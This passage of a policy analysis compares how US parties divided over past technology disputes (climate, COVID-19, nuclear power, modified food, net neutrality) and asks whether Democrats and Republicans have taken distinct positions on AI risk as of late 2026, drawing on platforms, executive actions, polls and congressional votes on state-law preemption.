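People's behavior differed too. *Partisan differences in physical distancing* (Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues, 2020) used location data from 15 million smartphones a day. Between March and May 2020, physical distancing was 14 percent lower in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 than in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The difference grew over time and persisted under stay-at-home orders. County figures can't show which individuals stayed home, and people in some places had jobs they could not do from home. But a county's vote predicted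 distancing better than its case numbers, population density or income.

Early votes in Congress would have misled an observer about how divided the parties were over COVID-19. On March 25, 2020, more than a month after the parties' messages were furthest apart, the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0. Senators of both parties wanted to send money to households and businesses, whatever they thought of the virus. The clearest party votes on pandemic policy itself came much later. In December 2021, the Senate voted 52 to 48 to cancel a federal vaccination-or-testing rule for large employers, with all 50 Republicans and two Democrats in favor, a party gap of 96 points. In March 2022, it voted 48 to 47, along party lines, to end the national emergency.

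Party platforms would have been little better as a sign for COVID-19. Republicans did not write a new platform in 2020, so they had no text on the pandemic to compare with the Democrats'.

### Nuclear power

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Congress voted twice that year on whether to suspend construction permits for new plants. The Senate rejected a six-month moratorium by 57 to 34, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Power* (1979). In November the House rejected an amendment from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, by 254 to 135, according to the League's *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979). The amendment would have blocked new permits until the government had carried out the recommendations of the Kemeny Commission, which had investigated the accident. President Carter's administration opposed both measures.

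Democrats must have split both times. Republicans held only 41 seats in the Senate and about 160 in the House, so at least 15 Democratic senators and more than 90 House Democrats must have voted no.

Nine months after the House vote, the Democratic Party adopted much of what President Carter had opposed. *The 1980 Democratic National Platform* called for no new licenses or permits until the Kemeny recommendations were fully in place, and pledged to retire nuclear plants in an orderly way as alternative fuels became available. The change may reflect a faction's strength more than a shift among Democratic voters, because Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the Senate moratorium with Gary Hart, was Carter's rival for the nomination. The 1980 Republican platform supported faster use of nuclear energy and treated the accident as evidence that well-run plants do not endanger the public. Ownership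 therefore counts as *sorted* in 1980 under the platform test.

There is little sign that the public had divided by party over nuclear power at that point. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, reviewed about 230 surveys and broke opinion down by sex, education, income, occupation, age and region, but not by party. The division between the sexes stood out. In one firm's polls from 1975 to 1978, support for building more plants ranged from 57 to 65 percent among men and from 34 to 53 percent among women. In a study of Californians' views on a nuclear ballot initiative, *Science policy by referendum*, Hensler and Hensler (1981) found that opposition was apparently not part of a well-defined ideology.

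The Three Mile Island accident did not transform opinion overall either. In Harris polls, supporters of building more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points before the accident, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Their lead fell to 1 point just afterward and recovered to 12 by January 1980.

Party figures are easier to find for later years. The figures below come from Carlson's *Core Opinions*, Gallup's 2009 poll, Gallup (2019), and Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

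| Year | Question | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Favor expanding nuclear energy | 53% | 39% | 14 points |
| 2009 | Favor using it | 71% | 52% | 19 points |
| 2019 | Favor using it | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
| 2025 | Favor using it | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| 2026 | Want more emphasis on it | 52% | 42% | 10 points |

The drop in the last row mostly comes from a change in the question. Many Republicans evidently favor nuclear energy without wanting more emphasis on it. The party gap on using nuclear energy was above 20 points in 2019 and again in 2025, but perhaps not in between. Republican support rose 12 points from 2023 to 2025, and Gallup attributes the overall increase to Republicans and independents. If Democratic support barely changed, the gap in 2023 was about 16 points. The rating for voters is therefore *partly sorted*.

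These gaps are modest for energy policy. In the 2026 poll, the gap was 59 points on wind and 49 on solar. Pew Research Center also found the parties less divided on nuclear power than on any other energy source, with 69 percent of Republicans and 52 percent of Democrats in favor of expanding it. Accidents have not reliably divided the parties. In April 2011, a month after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, Langer Research Associates (2011) found that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents opposed building new plants.

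Members of Congress, meanwhile, moved closer to agreement on nuclear power. In June 2024 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to pass the ADVANCE Act, which supports developing and deploying new nuclear technologies. Beyond Nuclear's *U.S. Senate passes pro-nuclear ADVANCE Act, 88 to 2* (2024) lists the opponents as Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Markey, who had proposed the House moratorium almost 45 years earlier. If Sanders counts as a Democrat, the party gap was at most 5 points. The Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Carper, Capito, Whitehouse Applaud Senate Passage of Nuclear Energy Bill* (2024) presents the act as a victory for both the climate and energy security, which suggests that each party had its own reason to support it.

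The lopsided count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the act was part of a bill on grants to fire departments. *How a nuclear bill became this Congress' first big energy win* notes that the same package had received more than 390 votes in the House. The House's February 2024 vote on a separate nuclear licensing bill, which passed 365 to 36, is a cleaner test. Even if all 36 opponents belonged to one party, support in the two parties would have differed by only about 20 percentage points.

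The two parties' 1980 platforms gave reason to expect decades of party-line votes on nuclear power, but that did not happen. Senators from both parties cooperated on it in 2024, although Gallup found a 28-point gap between the parties' voters nine months later. Politicians can evidently cooperate on a technology while their voters disagree about it, at least when voters have other priorities.

### Genetically modified food

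Congress divided over modified food in 2015 because of a Vermont law that would require labels on food made with genetically modified ingredients from July 2016. Food companies wanted Congress to override the law before other states followed. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill to preempt state labeling laws and keep labeling voluntary. Republicans voted 230 to 12 in favor and Democrats 138 to 45 against, a gap of 70 points between the parties, which was larger than on the Senate's first climate bill.

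Party didn't predict the public's views on genetically modified food. When Pew surveyed Americans in the spring of 2016, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. About one American in six cared a great deal about the issue, and three quarters of that group thought modified food was less healthy.

The House bill raised at least three questions besides whether the food was safe: whether government should require a label, whether states could set their own rules, and whether companies should bear the cost. Republicans and Democrats already disagreed about regulating business, and they did so again on this bill, so the vote was a poor guide to views on safety. Republicans usually favor state authority, but almost all of them voted to override Vermont's rules. A vote on preemption can therefore split along party lines even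 when voters in both parties are equally worried about the underlying risk.

The parties in Congress also compromised more easily than the 2015 vote implied they would. After a similar bill failed in the Senate, Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the agriculture committee, and Debbie Stabenow, its senior Democrat, wrote a compromise. It required companies to disclose modified ingredients but let them do so with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with a phone. It also preempted state labeling laws, including Vermont's. In July 2016 the Senate passed it 63 to 30, the House passed it 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it. The House had at most 247 Republicans, so at least 59 Democrats voted for it.

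The 2015 vote meets the threshold for calling Congress at least *partly sorted* on labeling modified food. Republicans also opposed mandatory labels in their 2016 platform, two weeks after the Senate passed a bill requiring disclosure. The party split did not extend to voters' views of the risk.

Donations to candidates would have shown little about whether modified food was becoming a party issue, because much of the money went into ballot measures. In California in 2012, food and seed companies spent roughly $45 million to defeat an initiative to require labels on modified food, which lost by less than three percentage points.

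### Net neutrality

Supporters of net neutrality want rules that stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, or charging websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the providers, has five seats. The president's party normally holds three, the most that either party may hold.

Republican officials were not always united against net neutrality rules. In 2006 Olympia Snowe, a Republican senator from Maine, co-wrote a net neutrality bill with a Democrat. In August 2008 the FCC's Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, joined two Democrats in ruling that Comcast had wrongly interfered with its customers' file-sharing. But that year's presidential nominees were already divided, with Obama promising to protect net neutrality and McCain opposing regulation to enforce it.

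FCC votes on net neutrality followed party lines for more than a decade. The commission's Democratic majority adopted rules in December 2010 and stronger ones in February 2015. Republicans repealed them in December 2017, and Democrats restored them in April 2024. All four votes were 3 to 2. A federal appeals court struck down the 2024 rules in January 2025.

A single 3–2 vote is weak evidence of a party's commitment, because only five people vote. If commissioners tend to vote with a chair of their own party, such a split is likely even on an issue few politicians care about. The repeated reversals are better evidence, because the policy changed whenever control of the commission did.

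In 2011 the House voted 240 to 179 to cancel the FCC's 2010 net neutrality rules, with only six Democrats in favor, and the Senate rejected the same resolution by 52 to 46 along party lines. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reverse the FCC's 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules, with support from all 49 members of the Democratic caucus and three Republicans, Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Lisa Murkowski. Counting the caucus as one party, the gap between the parties' support was 94 points. By the thresholds, votes were *sorted* in both 2011 and 2018.

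Voters in the two parties were much closer together. In December 2017 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats opposed repealing the net neutrality rules, a gap of 14 points. The following April the shares were 82 and 90 percent, a gap of 8 points. Voters therefore count as *not sorted*, even though most Republican voters disagreed with their party's senators.

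The surveys' design probably made agreement more likely. Respondents read a short briefing and arguments for and against the repeal before they answered, so they could judge the policy without knowing which party supported it. A party leader who campaigned on the issue might have moved many Republicans, as Nixon did with price controls. But by 2018, seven years after the votes of 2011, most Republican voters still had not followed their leaders, because they either did not know their leaders' position or did not care enough to adopt it.

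### Order and lead time

The table below counts the lead time from the first sign in any form to the last that appeared.

| Case | First sign | Last sign | Lead time | Missing or contrary sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Democratic ownership, by 1997 | Opposed platforms, 2012 | About 15 years | No rival money network |
| COVID-19 | Politicians' messages, February 2020 | Party-line Senate votes, 2021–22 | About 2 years | Unanimous Senate vote, March 2020 |
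| Nuclear power | Opposed platforms, 1980 | 20-point gap among voters, by 2019 | Up to 39 years | Bipartisan votes, 2024 |
| Modified food | House vote, 2015 | Republican platform, 2016 | 1 year | No gap among voters |
| Net neutrality | Opposed nominees, 2008 | Party-line votes in Congress, 2011 | 3 years | Small gap among voters |

The interval from the first sign among politicians to a 20-point gap among voters is more useful to someone who wants a warning before the public divides. It was about a month for COVID-19 and about five years for climate change. For nuclear power it could have been anything up to 39 years, because the gap may have widened and narrowed several times between polls. The surveys above showed no such gap on modified food or net neutrality. Averaging these intervals would be meaningless.

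These cases can disprove general rules, since one counterexample is enough. Voters did not divide over net neutrality within a few years of their leaders, so that kind of split is not inevitable. The fight over preemption of modified food laws was partisan even though fear of the food was not. On nuclear power, a party wrote an opposing position into its platform and later voted with the other side.

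These five cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs, because they were chosen for their different outcomes. Two of them left voters undivided, but the share among all technology disputes could be very different. Even a random sample of five would be too small to settle much. For example, none of these cases provides evidence that voters divided before politicians gave any sign. But if voters moved first in 45 percent of all disputes, a random sample of five would still contain no example about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

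The cases also don't show what makes an issue divide the parties quickly. COVID-19 had far more news coverage than net neutrality, but it also disrupted everyone's life, arrived in an election year and drew daily comment from a president. Any of these could explain the speed. The disputes also began in different periods. Party discipline in Congress was much weaker in 1979 than in 2021, so a dispute like the one over Three Mile Island might produce party-line votes if it began now. Anyone who sets the thresholds today already knows how these five disputes turned out, so the thresholds' reasonably good fit to the past is only weak evidence that they will work on a new issue.

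## Has either party taken ownership of a position on AI risk?

Democrats have come closer than Republicans to owning a position on AI risk. As of December 2026, their leaders agree that the government should act quickly on the dangers of advanced AI but disagree about what it should do. President Trump has publicly dismissed those dangers, but his administration has sought access to new models before their release, forced a company to withdraw two models and announced deadlines for outside audits. The Republican position is therefore less clear than his speeches suggest.

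### Biden's order and its repeal

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. According to Defense One (2024), its main provision on AI risk required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to share safety test results with the government. Such models are large, general-purpose models that could also serve military or other dangerous ends. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

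Much of the order had little to do with catastrophes. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, also lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination, job disruption and the government's own use of AI.

Republicans attacked the order as a whole. In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal it, calling it "dangerous" because it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing." The two-sentence passage, placed between entries on cryptocurrency and space, does not mention safety tests, weapons or loss of control. It repeated a promise Trump had already made at a rally.

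Time reported that the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's AI order worried some AI experts. Repeal would end the duty to share test results, whatever the motive. But Republicans could have wanted repeal because they objected only to the order's provisions on discrimination, or because they thought catastrophic risk was a fantasy. The platform is therefore good evidence that Republicans opposed Biden's policy, but weaker evidence of what they thought about AI risk.

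Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and signed a replacement three days later. His new order targeted policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation," Fortune (2025) reported, and he called for AI systems free from ideological bias. He also told officials to write an AI action plan and review the policies that resulted from Biden's order, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

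*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) sums up Trump's doctrine since then as building faster, regulating less and beating China. In December 2025 he extended it to the states with an order against their AI laws. Someone could support all of this and still believe that AI is dangerous, if they thought it would be worse for China to win. Trump took his clearest position so far on AI risk itself in Ireland on September 13, 2026, when he blamed new safety warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen," and added, "Whoever wins AI wins."

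### What the administration has done

Trump's actions in 2026 fit that remark poorly. In June, seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, he signed one that called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Biden had required companies to hand over test results, while Trump asked for early access to the models but did not legally require it.

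On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreigners' access to technology, to force the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the system is. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

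A Republican could defend all of this without accepting that AI might cause a catastrophe. Export controls are a familiar national security tool, and a government that wants to beat China has reasons to see powerful models early. Still, forcing a company to take products off the market goes well beyond asking for its test results. Based only on the two parties' 2024 platforms, a reader would probably have expected a Democratic administration to do that.

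The next step, on September 29, was milder. Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term he wants the government to use for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding."

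The signers immediately disagreed about what the text meant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start." David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety under Trump's leadership. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations," which is compatible with either view.

On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the six companies' commitments, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

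Some of these actions are better evidence of a change in the Republican position than others. The voluntary accord is the weakest, because a president risks little by signing one, and Basu describes this one as a way to make industry self-regulation official after an alarming run of safety failures. The June withdrawal is stronger evidence because it harmed an American company in an industry that Trump wants to promote. But it was a single case, and many of his supporters dislike that company's chief executive. The audit deadlines fall between the two. Anyone can check in January whether the companies have hired auditors, but the White House has announced no penalty for a company that hasn't.

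The president scrapped Biden's AI rules but also made AI companies accept auditors, so a Republican candidate in 2028 could claim to be continuing his approach while running on either deregulation or oversight.

### Democrats agree on urgency

In their 2024 platform, Democrats wrote about AI's dangers more directly than Republicans did. Center for AI Policy's *Democratic Platform Nails AI Strategy But Flubs AI Tactics* (2024) quotes the platform's warning that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril." The party also promised more money for the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that would develop ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

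The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety laws, complained that the platform's seven paragraphs on AI lacked any means of enforcement, except for a ban on voice impersonations. AI risk was also only one item among many. *US Election* (Miller and Iyer, 2024), a side-by-side list of the two parties' technology policies, includes the institute alongside workers' rights, discrimination in housing and health care, and the hiring of AI specialists for the government.

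The party finished the platform in July 2024, before Biden left the race, so it also reflected his views more than those of the eventual nominee, Kamala Harris. Harris had led the American delegation to the first global AI safety summit in November 2023 and announced the AI Safety Institute there. But Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* notes that she used the word "existential" both for threats to humanity and for harms that can ruin a person's life, such as deepfakes. Other Democrats were blunter. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked in December 2023 whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly pathogen, and Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

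By September 2026, Democratic leaders were treating the subject as an emergency. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called on lawmakers to act urgently and planned a September 15 meeting of his members to debate what to do. Former President Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, according to Basu.

Democrats had not agreed on a program then, and they still haven't. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that in June Representative Ted Lieu, who helps lead a House Democratic commission on AI, had promised Jeffries a framework by the end of the year. In late September, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement in Congress on what to do.

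The November midterms gave Democrats control of the next Congress, which made the question more pressing. Two weeks later, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reports that a Democratic group had just begun a campaign to work out how the party should answer voters' concerns before 2028. The campaign suggests that the party had not yet agreed on a policy. Its general message remains that the rapid growth of AI demands action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

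Some of this urgency may be ordinary opposition to a president who has embraced the industry. Worry about the budget deficit moved from one party to the other when the presidency changed hands, and worry about AI could do the same. Biden's executive order is the best evidence against this explanation, because Democrats wrote it while they held the presidency and would have to deal with its effects.

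Potential Democratic candidates for president in 2028 talk about technology far more than they did a year ago, but mostly about issues other than AI risk. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports on research by the firm Upswing for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation. Upswing analyzed nearly 30,000 posts on X by 21 potential candidates, and 3,868 press releases from the 16 who hold office, from January 1 to October 15, 2026. The candidates included Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Harris, Pete Buttigieg and Jon Ossoff. Mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases.

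The most common subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools. Phone bans aren't about AI, and a candidate can oppose a data center without having a view on whether a future model might escape control. The figures show that Democrats expect technology to be a good campaign issue, but they are poor evidence that the candidates share a position on AI risk.

### Dissenters in both parties

Not all of Trump's allies in Congress share his view that the harms from AI won't happen. In a television interview on the day of Trump's remarks in Ireland, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium on AI development. But he said he would call the House back to vote on regulation "if we had the solution," and proposed a summit with Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has been working with the Democrat Amy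 Klobuchar on a narrow bill about catastrophic risks.

Other Republicans have gone further. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is investigating AI's "existential risk," and Mike Rogers, the party's 2026 nominee for a Senate seat in Michigan, said that a warning from Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development." Rogers was running in a swing state, which gave him a reason to sound independent of Trump, but he was a Trump ally and could have said nothing. Hawley's position may matter more in the long run. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) treats him as a leading contender for 2028 and reports a fear that he could outflank Democrats on the issue.

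Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, have both called for more oversight of AI. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) presents them as allies on this point. Bannon holds no office, but he has a large audience among Trump's supporters, who might take a warning from him more seriously than the same warning from Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader.

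Republicans' defense of state AI laws is weaker evidence. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the loudest supporters of state regulation, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman, argued in November 2025 that states must keep the right to regulate AI. Either could hold that view out of concern for children's safety or a general belief in states' rights. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, interviewed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), named child-safety groups, religious Americans and workers as the people Trump should listen to. AI risk as defined here may be a low priority for those groups.

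Democrats disagree mostly about how far to go. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has made the much smaller demand that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wants a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, which would delay choosing a policy.

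Some Democrats also take care not to sound hostile to the technology. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, a strong critic of the industry's influence, told Weigel, "People want AI, but they want to be protected from abuse." Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts described the framework she wrote with a Republican as a way to act "without smothering American innovation." Her party's AI commission rejected it the day it was released.

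Winsor asked five Democratic pollsters and strategists why the party was reluctant to confront the industry. They blamed big money, timid leaders, short-term campaign incentives and old economic instincts. All five wanted a harder line, so they were unlikely to make the case for caution. A Democrat might reasonably worry that a ban would be unenforceable or would make the party seem opposed to a technology that many voters use.

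The divisions within each party therefore affect ownership of the issue differently. If Democrats settled on a program, it would almost certainly include some safety duty for AI developers, because nearly every faction wants at least that. It is much harder to predict what Republicans would settle on without Trump, because some want to slow AI down and others think the warnings are false.

### The companies' call for a slowdown

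In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns xAI, supported him. This is unusual in technology disputes. Oil companies did not ask Congress for a cap on emissions in 1997, and food companies fought labels on modified food. Democrats and Republicans can fall back on their usual views of business when an industry fights regulation, but it is not obvious how to apply those views when its leaders ask for regulation.

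Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow themselves down. If they really think progress is too fast, he argued, they can stop without asking Washington to hold back their competitors. Johnson made much the same point. The usual answer is that a company that slows down alone falls behind, and the most advanced models then come from whoever cares least about the danger. Sacks can respond that a company hoping to protect its lead would say the same thing.

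The argument intensified in November, when Amodei proposed legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry instead of the public, for instance because only the largest companies can afford to comply.

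Some people on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), who write for the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. But they want the government to use the laws it already has, while Sacks wants it to leave the companies alone.

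Trust in the AI companies is a poor guide to a person's party. Rogers, a Republican, believed Amodei and called for a slowdown. Sanders wants to go well beyond what the companies have requested, and many of his supporters would be appalled to be on the same side as the companies' chief executives. As long as this confusion lasts, voters will struggle to identify a party line on AI risk.

Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman," after Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again." If Trump's supporters come to see safety warnings as the product of one disliked company and its Democratic friends, they could reject the warnings. Republican voters seem to have reacted this way to Democratic leaders on climate change. Rogers's statement is evidence that not every Republican politician had rejected the warnings by September.

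### Data centers and jobs

The parties' positions on other AI disputes are easier to see, and an observer could easily mistake them for positions on AI risk.

| Dispute | Republicans | Democrats | How opposed are they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Trump dismisses warnings, but his administration has sought early access and audits | Leaders want urgent action and have no agreed program | Partly |
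| Data centers | Trump wants companies to build them faster | Many candidates want limits, or want companies to pay more for power | More clearly, with exceptions in the states |
| Jobs and wealth | Trump is open to public stakes in AI firms | The 2024 platform promises workers a fair share, and Sanders wants a 50% public stake | Little |

Democrats have had the most success with data centers. In the November 2025 elections, several of their candidates pushed companies to pay more for the electricity the centers use, and Weigel reports that Democrats won wherever they campaigned on limits to AI. Winsor calls data centers a "partial exception" to the party's failure to turn public anger into a clear fight. But the parties aren't completely divided on the issue. According to Mills and Curi, politicians have proposed bans in both Republican-majority and Democratic-majority states, although only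 New York has passed a moratorium.

Sanders and Trump are unusual allies on who should profit from AI. In June 2026 Sanders announced a plan for a public fund that would take half of each major AI company. Within days Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" and that he would discuss government stakes with the companies. Trump talked about sharing the money, while Sanders also wants the government to use its shares to block harmful decisions, which gives his plan some bearing on safety.

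Polls on which party the public trusts also don't separate catastrophic risk from issues like electricity bills and chatbots. Mills and Curi cite a September 2026 YouGov poll in which likely voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to respond to AI. Winsor cites a Navigator Research poll in which 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, social media and AI. The two results are compatible, because Democrats can lead among all likely voters even if most swing voters trust neither party.

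Political professionals have given different accounts of whether either party leads on AI. In September Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Sanders, called trust on AI "a true jump ball," meaning that either party could win it. By the end of October, Reset Tech's US director, Rishi Bharwani, thought that Democrats were "taking a meaningful advantage." Both men want politicians to take on the industry. Jacquez's remark could serve as a challenge to do so and Bharwani's as encouragement, so neither is much use for measuring which party is ahead.

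### The reading

Ownership of AI risk is *partly sorted* as of December 2026, because only one party has taken a clear position on it.

The 2024 platforms fall short of the threshold for the higher reading, though there is a respectable case for it. The Democrats praised Biden's order, the Republicans promised to repeal it, and the two nominees split the same way. Climate change counted as sorted by nominees in 2004 on similar grounds. But the climate bill that divided Bush and Kerry did little besides cap emissions, whereas Biden's order covered subjects ranging from weapons to housing discrimination, and the Republicans cited innovation and ideology as their reasons for repeal. The platforms would have met the threshold if the Republicans had promised to end safety testing on the grounds that the danger was imaginary.

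The Democrats have a clear position. They put the need to evaluate dangerous capabilities in a platform, acted on it in office and returned to it with more urgency in 2026. Trump says the harms won't happen, but neither other Republican leaders nor his own officials have consistently followed that remark. Arguing that he has the clear position and the Democrats have only a general concern would therefore give his remark a lot of weight, and it would still mean that only one party has a clear position.

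In some ways, the parties' positions on AI risk resemble their positions on climate in the late 1990s, when Democrats had claimed the issue and Republicans had no settled answer. Democrats have a weaker claim to AI risk, because on climate they had the Kyoto Protocol to defend by 1997. A Republican president has also used federal power to get a frontier model off the market, and nothing comparable happened on climate.

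The answer can next change in the summer of 2028, when the parties hold their conventions, adopt platforms and formally choose their nominees. Trump cannot run again, so the Republicans will have to decide whether his dismissal of the risk was the party's view or only his own, unless they avoid the question by writing no new platform, as they did in 2020. The answer would then depend on the nominees' own positions.

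Ownership would move to *sorted* if Republicans promised to block safety duties on frontier developers and Democrats promised to impose them. Opposing promises about data centers would not move it there, even if the debate over them were heated. If both parties promised mandatory testing, the reading would fall to *not sorted*, and the 2024 dispute over Biden's order would look like one of the short-lived links between issue and party that Carmines and Stimson considered fairly common.

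## Do members of Congress divide by party on preemption and frontier AI bills?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress increasingly talk about AI differently, but as of December 2026 neither chamber has held a recorded vote on a stand-alone bill about AI risk. The best-known votes so far were on preemption, and they are easy to misread. In May 2025 the House split almost entirely along party lines on a budget bill that included a ban on state AI laws. Less than six weeks later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

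### One moratorium, two opposite votes

The House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut taxes and spending and barred states and cities from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. According to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025), 215 Republicans voted for the bill, 2 voted against it, and 1 voted "present," while all 212 Democrats who took part voted no. Among members who voted yes or no, the party gap in support was 99.1 percentage points.

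The moratorium took up about two pages of a very long bill on taxes, health care and the border. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Like most votes on large packages, the vote on this bill is almost no evidence about whether AI risk is becoming a party issue.

The moratorium was weaker by the time it reached the Senate floor. The Senate version would only have kept states that regulate AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, then negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's online safety. Blackburn backed out during the voting session and joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban altogether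 (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). The amendment's stated purpose was to strike the whole section on support for AI, which also removed the fund (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025).

Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican, was the only senator who voted to keep the section. The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the two independents who sit with the Democrats:

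party gap = | 52 ÷ 53 − 47 ÷ 47 | = | 98.1% − 100% | = 1.9 points

The apparent agreement in this vote is consistent with a wide range of real opinion. The Markup (2025) attributes the moratorium's defeat to a handful of Republican dissenters and a united Democratic Party. With all 47 Democrats opposed, removing the moratorium took only four Republican votes. If the other 49 Republicans had voted to keep it, the amendment to strike it would still have passed, 51 to 49, and the party gap would have been 92.5 points. Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little to gain from voting for it on the record. Cruz, for example, voted to strike it after spending weeks trying to save a version of it.

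The vote is some evidence that Republican senators had no firm party line on preemption in July 2025, because they could have lost three of their own members and still kept the moratorium. It is much weaker evidence about where the parties stand on AI risk. The Republican dissenters, as The Markup describes them, worried about deepfakes, jobs and the rights of states. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors had also written to Congress against the moratorium, as had parents whose children died after being harmed online. Like the senators who voted for Byrd-Hagel in 1997, these people could all support the same text for different reasons.

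### Preemption without a roll call

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders, with Trump's encouragement, looked for a way to add it to the defense bill that Congress passes every year and many members are reluctant to oppose. Members of both parties objected, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that preemption would have to go somewhere else. Leaders presumably dropped it because they lacked the votes, but there was no roll call, so we don't know whose votes they lacked.

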